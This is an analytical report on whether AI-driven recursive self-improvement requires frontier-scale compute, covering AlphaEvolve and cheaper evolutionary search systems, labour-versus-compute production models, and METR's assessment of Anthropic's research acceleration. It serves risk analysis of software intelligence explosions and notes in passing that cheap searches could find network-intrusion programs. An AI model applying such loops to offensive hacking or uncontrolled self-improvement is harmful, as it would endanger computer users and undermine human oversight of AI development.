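AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and the best general method since Volker Strassen's work in 1969 had taken 49. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making 15 successive changes to a program that searches for such methods. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

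Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more work, even if its processors are half idle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and *m* the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's rule sends the job to the machine with the highest value of

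−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

If a job would use half of the processor capacity and half of the memory, the score is −3. If it would use 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −5.25. The rule therefore favours machines where the job would leave processor capacity and memory in balance. Google introduced it across all its data centres, and it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

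AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel (a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip) that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. It found a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, which is a separate discovery from the 48-multiplication method. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the kernel had probably taken up only about 5% of that time. The work took days instead of several months of engineering.

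Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered, and found that a better model was one of several things that helped. On the matrix problem, three reduced versions each did worse than the full system at the same compute budget: one with only a single small model, one that always started from the original program, and one that gave the model no background on the problem.

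### Cheaper successors

Most later systems compete on a few of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. In circle packing, the goal is to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the goal is to spread out the differences between the members of two sets of whole numbers as evenly as possible. The autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with a reversed and shifted copy of itself.

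ShinkaEvolve needed the fewest attempts. It beat AlphaEvolve's first circle packing after trying 150 programs, written by a mix of closed models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. If each program took 20,000 tokens at $15 per million, the search would have cost about $45.

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used one open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and retrained it during the search. The search produced 512 programs at each of its 65 steps, and eight A100s, which are older data-centre GPUs, were enough to run it.

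TTT-Discover also retrains its model as it searches. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) ran it on gpt-oss-120b with a training rule that strongly favours the best attempts. A search of 25,600 attempts cost about $500, excluding the cost of running the programs it wrote. On the mathematical problems, each program could run for at most ten minutes. With two processors per program, at four cents an hour each, running them would add at most about $340.

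The same researchers gave OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, the same model and number of attempts, so its cost was probably similar.

| System | Model | Programs tried | Cost | Circle packing (higher is better) | Erdős overlap (lower) | First autocorrelation (lower) | Second autocorrelation (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | – | – | 2.634 | 0.380927 | 1.50973 | 0.9414 |
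| AlphaEvolve, best of two papers | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | Thousands | Unknown | 2.63598 | 0.380924 | 1.50317 | 0.9610 |
| OpenEvolve | gpt-oss-120b | 25,600 | Hundreds of dollars (estimate) | – | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Several closed models | 150 | $45 (estimate) | 2.63598 | – | – | – |
| ThetaEvolve | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | About 33,000 | Hundreds of dollars (estimate) | 2.63598 | – | 1.50681 | 0.9469 |
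| TTT-Discover | gpt-oss-120b; Qwen3-8B on circle packing | 25,600 | $500 | 2.63598 | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |

TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on two of the four problems, tied on circle packing and fell slightly short on the second autocorrelation problem. OpenEvolve fell short on all three problems in this comparison, but its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish its answer. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another open-source system, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

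The cheapest search with known hardware used a single workstation card. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) reports matching the best circle packing with Qwen3-8B in a run of about 32 hours. The run would cost less than $100 even at the price of a rented H100.

The amount of computation is tiny by frontier standards. An average TTT-Discover attempt used about 19,000 tokens, or 490 million for the whole search, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5 billion parameters for each token. Allowing 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token and 6 to train on it gives

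4.9 × 10⁸ tokens × 8 × 5 × 10⁹ FLOP per token ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

That is one five-millionth of 10²⁶ FLOP, or less than a day's work for one H100 running at 30% of its peak speed.

Unlike packing circles in a square, writing faster GPU kernels might improve a language model. TTT-Discover wrote a kernel for a protein-prediction model. The kernel ran in 1,161 microseconds on an H100, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a public contest. SIA later beat this record. In a second contest, on an operation DeepSeek uses to run its models, TTT-Discover's kernels were no better than the best human entry.

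### Whether it helped to know the answer

A later group has an advantage if it knows a better solution exists. Wang, Su and colleagues told their model that AlphaEvolve had reached 2.635 on circle packing, and that the best arrangement probably used circles of different sizes. On the first autocorrelation problem, their system set a record of 1.50313 only when it started from AlphaEvolve's solution, to which it made mostly small adjustments. Without that solution, it reached 1.50681, which beat the best human result but not AlphaEvolve's.

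TTT-Discover is better evidence that a small group can make a discovery of its own. It started from random functions and reached bounds that nobody had known were possible. But part of its progress on the first autocorrelation problem came from an approach that mathematicians had already published. Nobody appears to have run the same system with and without a known target, so it is uncertain how much a known target helps.

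AlphaEvolve also had expert help in choosing problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to set them up. Even so, it improved on the best known solution for only about one in five of the problems it was given. If a small group had the same success rate at $500 a search, each discovery would cost about $2,500. METR warns that published reports are biased towards successes, so the true cost could be higher.

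### The model has to be good enough, but not the best

Extra attempts can't always make up for a weak model. Wang, Su and colleagues also tried a model with 1.5 billion parameters on circle packing. Its best score after generating 307,200 programs was 2.25, and retraining raised that only to 2.52. The 8-billion-parameter model beat the human record of 2.634 after generating about 33,000 programs, even without retraining.

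A larger model helped further on harder problems. With Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover scored 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, slightly worse than the best human result. With gpt-oss-120b, it set the record. That model is open-weight, and TTT-Discover used it to beat AlphaEvolve's published bounds within eight months of DeepMind's first AlphaEvolve paper, so needing a strong model gave Google only a short lead on these problems.

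For some problems, even the search method mattered little. Yuksekgonul and colleagues sampled 25,600 independent attempts from gpt-oss-120b, and the best one beat AlphaEvolve on the Erdős problem. The same approach failed badly on the protein kernel, where its best program took 5,390 microseconds.

Retraining can also make a model better at searching in general. After Wang, Su and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on circle packing, it also made faster progress on other mathematical problems. This is a modest form of self-improvement, though the model started from a low level.

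Yu and Yang found a limit to how far such skill carries over. They froze the best agent from the end of each of their two searches and used it to start a new search. One new search stalled early and did worse than either search with the original, unimproved agent. The evolved agents had probably adapted to the late stage of a search, when the solutions are already good.

### Someone has to write a good evaluator

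The evaluator is often harder to obtain than the model, and even experts make mistakes when they write one. On a third autocorrelation problem, AlphaEvolve's evaluator was supposed to ignore minus signs and then find the largest value in a list, but it did these steps in the reverse order. For a list containing 3 and −5, it would return 3 instead of 5. The resulting record of 1.4557 was therefore for a slightly different problem.

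Setting up a search can also take a lot of skilled labour that more graphics cards wouldn't replace. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

Testing each candidate takes little computing for most mathematical problems. *CURIO* (2026) lists time limits of 530 to 1,100 seconds on one or two processors for problems like those in the table. AlphaEvolve can also handle candidates that each take around 100 hours of computing to test. Testing alone would cost $300,000 to $600,000 for 2,000 such candidates on rented H100s. A small group could still use the method on such a problem, but it could afford very few attempts.

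AI research has problems at both ends of this range. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve how a language model divides work among its specialised parts. They tested each candidate by training a small model with 82 million active parameters on 2 billion tokens. That takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or roughly an hour on an H100, so the 30 candidates they tried would cost $40 to $85 at ideal efficiency. The best method also outperformed a widely used one in a model with 2.7 billion parameters. This does not show that the gain would hold at frontier scale, where METR notes that checking a new pretraining method may cost millions of dollars.

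Google's practical discoveries depended on evaluators that outsiders couldn't easily copy. Google tested the scheduling rule in a simulator built on records from its data centres, and tested the kernel on its own chips with examples from its engineers. A university could have run the search, but it would have had no way to score the results.

### A discovery is worth more to whoever has more compute

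A 1% saving is worth $1 million on a $100 million training run and $100 on a $10,000 run. If a method saves a share *s* of a compute bill *C*, and finding it costs *D*, the net gain is

*s* × *C* − *D*

If a search costs $500 and finds a method that saves 1% of compute costs, the company with the $100 million run gains $999,500, while the group with the $10,000 run loses $400. The group would have to use the method on five such runs, or $50,000 of compute, to break even. If the search costs $100, as it might on a single card, the group breaks even after one run.

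Google has kept finding uses for AlphaEvolve. In May 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had cut by 20% the extra data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage, and had led to a way of reducing the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. AlphaEvolve also helps design Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, described as TPUs helping to design their successors.

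But companies behind the frontier can benefit too. Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve for cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and followed with a general release in July 2026.

Small groups can also share discoveries. If one group publishes a method that saves 1%, and 10,000 groups each use it on a $10,000 run, they save $1 million in total. The group that paid for the search still loses money, but many researchers publish for reasons other than money.

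The economics matter most for a self-sustaining loop, which has to get back at least as much as it spends. If a group with a $10,000 budget spends $500 on a search, finds a 1% saving and uses it once, it ends up with less compute than it started with. A company with a $100 million run can afford thousands of failed searches at that price for each success. This is the best support these systems provide for the claim that such a loop needs frontier resources, although the formula alone requires only a large compute bill, not one of the largest in the world.

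A bounded loop can be useful even if it doesn't save as much compute as it uses. Someone who wants a program that breaks into computer networks needs only one that works, and can pay for the search with outside money. The successors to FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are evidence that such a search doesn't need frontier-scale compute, because an open-weight model, a good evaluator and a few hundred dollars can be enough to find something new.

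## Whether AI labour can replace experiment compute

AI can think of ideas for better training methods and write the code to test them, but finding out whether they work requires running the tests on chips. A software intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware, is therefore plausible only if extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiment compute. Whether labour can substitute for compute also matters to a small group that downloads a capable model, because the download gives it research labour but no chips to run experiments on.

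### Why an explosion would start where the chips are

Once an AI can do a human researcher's work, the size of a research team depends on how many copies of the AI its owner can run, which depends on inference compute. The copies also need experiment compute to test their ideas. A company with a thousand times as many chips as a university can run a thousand times as many automated researchers and give them a thousand times as much compute for experiments. As its algorithms improve, it can also run more copies on each chip. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) quotes Amodei's view that AI's help in making smarter AI could turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage". Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's guess that AI companies use their own models with 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do.

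This is a good argument about who would reach dangerous recursive self-improvement first, but it doesn't settle whether a small group could reach it at all. That depends on how far AI labour can replace experiment compute.

### One formula, two very different answers

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Let *K* be experiment compute, *L* research labour (human or AI) and *Y* the amount of useful research. A common choice is

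*Y* = (*aK*^*p* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *a* is the weight on compute, and *p* determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert *p* into the elasticity of substitution:

*s* = 1 / (1 − *p*)

When *s* is below 1, a fixed amount of either compute or labour limits output, however much of the other a group has. When *s* is close to zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. When *s* is above 1, a group can get by with very little of one input if it has enough of the other.

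Take *a* = 0.5 and start with *K*, *L* and *Y* all equal to 1. Suppose AI then multiplies labour by 1,000 while experiment compute stays fixed, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. If *s* is 0.5, then *p* is −1 and

*Y* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2.0

If *s* is 2, then *p* is 0.5 and

*Y* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

Now suppose a group has as much labour as a large company but only a thousandth of the compute. Its output is 0.2% of the company's when *s* is 0.5, and 27% when *s* is 2.

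| *s* | Output with 1,000 times the labour | Output with a thousandth of the compute | Labour needed to make up for the lost compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 0.2% | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 32 times | 3% | 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | 266 times | 27% | 3.9 times as much |

The ceiling on output depends on *s*. With unlimited labour and the original amount of compute, output can at most double when *s* is 0.5, but it can rise 16-fold when *s* is 0.8 and 512-fold when *s* is 0.9. So compute could be a bottleneck and still allow a very large speed-up first. But getting near the higher ceilings would take an enormous amount of labour. At *s* = 0.9, a thousand times the labour raises output only about 17-fold.

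The 27% figure is also too high for most small groups because AI labour needs inference compute. A group with a thousandth of the company's chips can run only a thousandth as many copies of the same model. When both inputs shrink by the same factor, the formula gives a thousandth of the output whatever the value of *s*. The group could buy AI labour from a provider, but matching the company's AI labour would then take the company's budget instead of its chips. Easy substitution would mostly help a group with plenty of skilled people and little hardware, such as a large community of open-source developers.

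### What four companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate *s* from how AI companies divide their spending between compute and staff. They used data from OpenAI for 2016 to 2024, DeepMind for 2014 to 2024, Anthropic for 2022 to 2024, and DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. If *s* were 2.58, a company would use six times as much compute per employee when wages doubled relative to the price of compute, and if *s* were zero, it would keep compute per employee the same.

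The baseline estimate is 2.58, which would mean that labour is a good replacement for compute. An alternative version of the analysis gives −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace compute at all.

The two versions differ in what they count. The baseline counts raw research compute. The alternative counts the experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models:

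number of experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* allows for smaller tests. If researchers can predict a frontier result from runs a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000.

Over these years, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Per unit of computation, compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to have switched to the cheaper input, as they would if compute and labour were substitutes. But frontier models grew so quickly that the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Measured by the cost of an experiment, companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with labour.

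Both numbers are hard to trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI's research spending was a third of its training spending in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, so nine times as much went to everything else. That ratio is 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used, though the two sources may divide research from training differently.

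The baseline has better data but a different weakness. If it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate fell sharply. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The figures also end in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did none of the research up to then, so at best the figures measure how well human researchers replaced compute.

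### A condition that doesn't mention compute

Whitfill and Wu also work out when an explosion would happen. Let *A* be the quality of a company's algorithms. In their model,

rate of improvement in *A* = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *Y*^*λ*

The exponent *φ* captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work at the same time, and *θ* is a constant. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows with *A*. If hardware stays fixed, runaway growth requires

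- *φ* + *λ* > 1 when *s* is above 1;
- *φ* + (1 − *a*)*λ* > 1 when *s* is exactly 1;
- *φ* > 1 when *s* is below 1.

When *s* is below 1, an explosion requires a condition that Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. So if labour and compute are poor substitutes, a software intelligence explosion probably can't happen anywhere, even at the largest companies.

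None of the conditions depends on how much compute there is. As in Burtsev's model, a loop that could run away on OpenAI's chips could also run away on Harvard's, only more slowly. Suppose people do a negligible share of the research, and a group starts with the company's algorithms and a thousandth of its chips, split the same way between inference and experiments. The group's *Y* is a thousandth of the company's at every level of *A*, so by the equation its progress is 1,000^*λ* times slower. An explosion that took the company one year would take the group 1,000 years if *λ* is 1, and about 32 years if *λ* is 0.5.

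This somewhat supports the view that a shortage of compute only delays recursive self-improvement, although the delay could be so long that it is little different from preventing it. The model also makes research easier for small groups than it really is, because it treats experiments as perfectly divisible. In practice, a thousandth of a frontier training run would reveal less than a thousandth of what the full run does.

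In the version that counts near-frontier experiments, compute is less of an obstacle for a group that only wants to improve small models. If its models are a thousandth the size of frontier models, it can run just as many full-scale tests with a thousandth of the research compute. It would be short of labour instead, and its findings might not hold for larger models.

### Replies to the bottleneck objection

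Whitfill and Wu recommend a post by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, as a summary of the debate over this objection. They describe the case for substitution themselves, saying that more labour can replace some experiments through better design and selection. A team with plenty of time can think harder about which ideas to test, and run small trials to improve the large ones.

In their formula, good researchers raise *x*. If AI could predict a frontier result from runs a tenth the size of those needed today, a laboratory could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold *x* constant, so their estimates don't allow for this. But somebody eventually has to check such predictions against large runs, and only the companies can afford many of those.

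Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't let a company run more experiments near its own frontier without new hardware. The algorithms also make the frontier model more capable for its compute, so testing ideas near that frontier takes as much compute as before. A group aiming for a fixed level of ability does benefit, because its target stays the same and its experiments need less compute.

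How much labour can achieve also varies across parts of AI development. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a finished model cheaper to run, and less with new model designs. Some of this easily checked work has limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no researcher, human or artificial, can make it more than twice as fast. A small group might therefore progress quickly on this kind of work and then run out of improvements to make.

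Companies can also get round the bottleneck by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues draw on a 2026 paper by Davidson and others for a model in which better AI brings in money, the money pays for compute and data, and these make the AI better still. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration then becomes

core loop + indirect economic loops + direct economic loop > 1

In the core loop, better algorithms make AI better at finding algorithms. The indirect economic loops run through extra training compute and data, and the direct one runs through extra compute for experiments and AI researchers. Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply a core loop of about 0.6, so the economic loops would have to contribute more than 0.4 to bring the total above 1. That may be easier than raising the core loop to 1, but the result would no longer be a *software* intelligence explosion, because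 the stock of hardware would be growing.

The model can describe a whole economy or a single company's revenue. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and has increased its compute spending about fourfold a year, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A hobbyist who runs an open-weight model has no company revenue, and so has only the core loop. This difference in revenue is a better reason than the production function alone to expect self-sustaining loops at large companies, because revenue affects whether a loop sustains itself as well as how fast it runs.

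### Anthropic's faster year

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest outside look at a company adding AI labour on a large scale. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

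The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends partly on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace.

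METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks some of what METR saw would help developers with less compute than Anthropic, or at least its closest rivals.

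METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### How much labour a doubling would take

If overall progress has doubled, AI must have far more than doubled research labour. Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's result to estimate how much in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

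A model's capability depends on its training compute and on the efficiency of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. Suppose compute and algorithms each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units a year to four, with compute still adding one, requires three from algorithms, which is three times their old rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up.

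Labour is only one input to better algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and that *s* is 1, so progress on algorithms rises with the square root of labour. Making that progress two to three times faster then takes four to nine times as much labour. Because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten times, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

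Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain in this sense is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day outside. That is worth much more than having ten researchers for every one Anthropic employs, because ten people duplicate each other's work and have to wait for one another. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a similar definition, under which staff would do four hours' work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote it, thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold gain of this kind.

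The tenfold figure also assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. If *s* is 0.5 and the weights are equal, no amount of labour could more than double progress on algorithms without extra compute, so most of Cotra's range would be impossible. METR's finding would therefore be good evidence that labour can replace experiments, if we knew that Anthropic had not also expanded its experiment compute faster than before.

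### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic probably did. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

progress on algorithms ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

This is the production function above with *s* equal to 1 and slightly more weight on labour. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip becomes more valuable. A company that can buy chips at a constant price should then increase experiment compute by the same factor as labour.

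Suppose AI doubles the labour. Without extra chips, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. If the company also doubles its experiment compute, progress speeds up by a further factor of 2^0.45, or 1.37, and the two together double it. On this accounting, AI labour is responsible for 55% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI. Since METR attributed 80% of the total acceleration to AI, labour's share of the total is 44% and experiment compute's is 36%.

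The same reasoning would lower Cotra's estimate of the labour needed to make algorithmic progress two to three times faster. If experiment compute grew in step with labour, this speedup would initially take two to three times as much labour, rather than four to nine times.

The main weakness of Tadepalli's argument is that it infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. You's figures don't establish whether there was extra experiment compute, because they include compute used to serve customers. They also show rapid growth over several years, whereas an acceleration would require experiment compute to grow faster than before. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a machine-written article about the post, METR ruled out training compute as the cause but did not rule out experiment compute. The article also quotes a member of Anthropic's staff who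 felt "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute". That fits Tadepalli's account, but it is one person's impression.

The assumption of a constant price is also doubtful, because Anthropic has to buy extra chips in a tight market or take them from training and customers. Barlark reports that Tadepalli concedes this, and calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. A smaller rise would put the share between the constant-price estimate and 80%.

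METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, METR could reasonably credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra chips, since Anthropic would have had neither without AI. Tadepalli's figure is closer to what would have happened if Anthropic had received the AI but no additional chips. That comparison is more useful for a small group, which can download a model but can't expand its hardware in proportion.

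Tadepalli concludes that the result favours regulations that restrict experiment compute. Checking this would require knowing how Anthropic's experiment compute changed before and after October 2025. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular public figures on how the company allocates its compute, along with measures of how much research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Figures going back to 2024 that separated experiments from final training runs would settle much of the dispute.

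### A group with a thousandth of the compute

With Tadepalli's exponents, a group that had Anthropic's workforce and a thousandth of its experiment compute would make progress at

0.001^0.45 ≈ 0.045

or about 4% of Anthropic's pace. What took the company a month would take the group almost two years. To keep up, it would need 285 times as much research labour as the company. If it had only a thousandth of the labour as well, its pace would fall to 0.1%.

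The exponents are uncertain, and they affect both how much of the acceleration is due to AI and the prospects of small groups. If companies spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, each input's exponent should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models, which would make compute more important than Tadepalli assumes. The table applies three sets of exponents to the acceleration at Anthropic and to a group with a thousandth of the compute. For Anthropic, it assumes that experiment compute grew at the same rate as labour.

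| Exponents (labour, compute) | AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration | Small group's pace with equal labour | Labour needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 72% | 50% | 2.2 times as much |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 44% | 4% | 285 times as much |
| 0.33, 0.67 | 27% | 1% | 1 million times as much |

The more of Anthropic's acceleration comes from labour alone, the better the prospects for groups with few chips. Someone who accepts METR's 80% as a measure of what labour can do by itself should therefore worry more about small groups than someone who accepts Tadepalli's reply. But even in the first row, the small group is assumed to have as much labour as Anthropic. To get that much, it would have to run thousands of agents on hardware it doesn't own.

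Smaller companies are in a much better position than hobbyists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, and that having less compute makes it harder for such companies to run experiments. A company with the same labour as Anthropic and a tenth of its experiment compute would progress at 35% of Anthropic's pace, according to Tadepalli's exponents. If a shortage of experiments is what keeps outsiders from a self-sustaining loop, it handicaps a company of that size only modestly, though it would severely limit a university.

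These figures all describe a general race to improve algorithms, in which the small group needs the same kind of experiments as the company. A scaffold loop needs few such experiments, unlike the agents in METR's speedrun study. Someone trying to make an open-weight model better at breaking into computers can check each attempt on a few rented machines, so having a thousandth of Anthropic's chips would slow that work far less than you would expect from the 4% figure.

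## Whether the compute requirement falls for smaller actors

On the delay view, the compute needed for a dangerous loop falls each year until small groups can afford it. That can happen only if better algorithms work on small compute budgets as well as large ones, or if small groups obtain models that others trained on large budgets.

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

*Compute-equivalent gain* is the researchers' name for what Tom Brown called a compute multiplier: how many times more compute the old training method would need to achieve the same result. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat this gain as a function of scale, *f*(*C*). Whatever the old method achieves with compute *C*, the new one achieves with

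*C* / *f*(*C*)

If *f* is the same at every scale, a hobbyist and a frontier laboratory save the same proportion of their compute. If *f* rises with *C*, the laboratory saves a larger proportion, and a small experiment may show no benefit.

Some methods clearly help at small scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI's newsletter, describes tests by a University of Chicago team on a cut-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three methods together gave a gain of about 3.5: LayerNorm, which keeps the numbers passing through the network in a steady range; RoPE, which encodes each token's position in the text; and FlashAttention, which speeds up the step that relates tokens to one another. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of operations, so part of the gain probably comes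 from faster use of the same chips.

Josephson contrasts this with 10- to 50-fold gains from the transformer at large scale, and estimates that advances of that kind account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. Such advances can be hard to spot in small tests. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, looked unimportant in 2019 because researchers tried it mainly on models that weren't short of memory. But the Chicago team sorted methods partly by which published models used them, without testing each one at several sizes.

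Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at different model sizes up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The extrapolated gap at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is 352-fold. Better advice on how to divide a budget between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. Everything else they counted adds a factor of only 2.6.

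Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain over the period may be only about 20-fold.

This is good evidence that better algorithms have helped large developers more. It is weaker evidence that small groups today can't benefit from them, because 10¹⁶ FLOP is a tiny amount of compute. One H100-class card running at 30% of its peak speed performs that many operations in about half a minute, and someone who rents the card for a month has nearly 80,000 times as much compute. Even a hobbyist is well past the point where transformers show their advantage. The finding matters more for future discoveries. If the next major design shows its advantage only above 10²⁵ FLOP, a university could not discover it or benefit from it.

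Some measured progress also doesn't help a group whose compute stays the same. If developers stopped inventing anything and only trained the same modern transformer in ever larger runs, their efficiency wouldn't improve relative to last year's transformer, but it would still appear to improve by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the run.

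Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that progress hasn't slowed as near-frontier runs have become rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. Harvard's cluster could run experiments of that size, but only a few at a time.

### Muon, a method that came from a tiny model

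The best counterexample is Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights). AdamW was the standard optimizer for most of a decade. Muon takes a running average of recent corrections to a table of weights and evens out its strength across directions, so that a few directions don't dominate the update.

Muon's inventors developed the optimizer for the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest METR later used to test agents. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) report in *Muon* that a 124-million-parameter model trained with it learned over 30% more from each example, for less than 3% extra running time. Large developers then adopted it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon. Kimi K2 has roughly 8,000 times as many parameters as the NanoGPT model.

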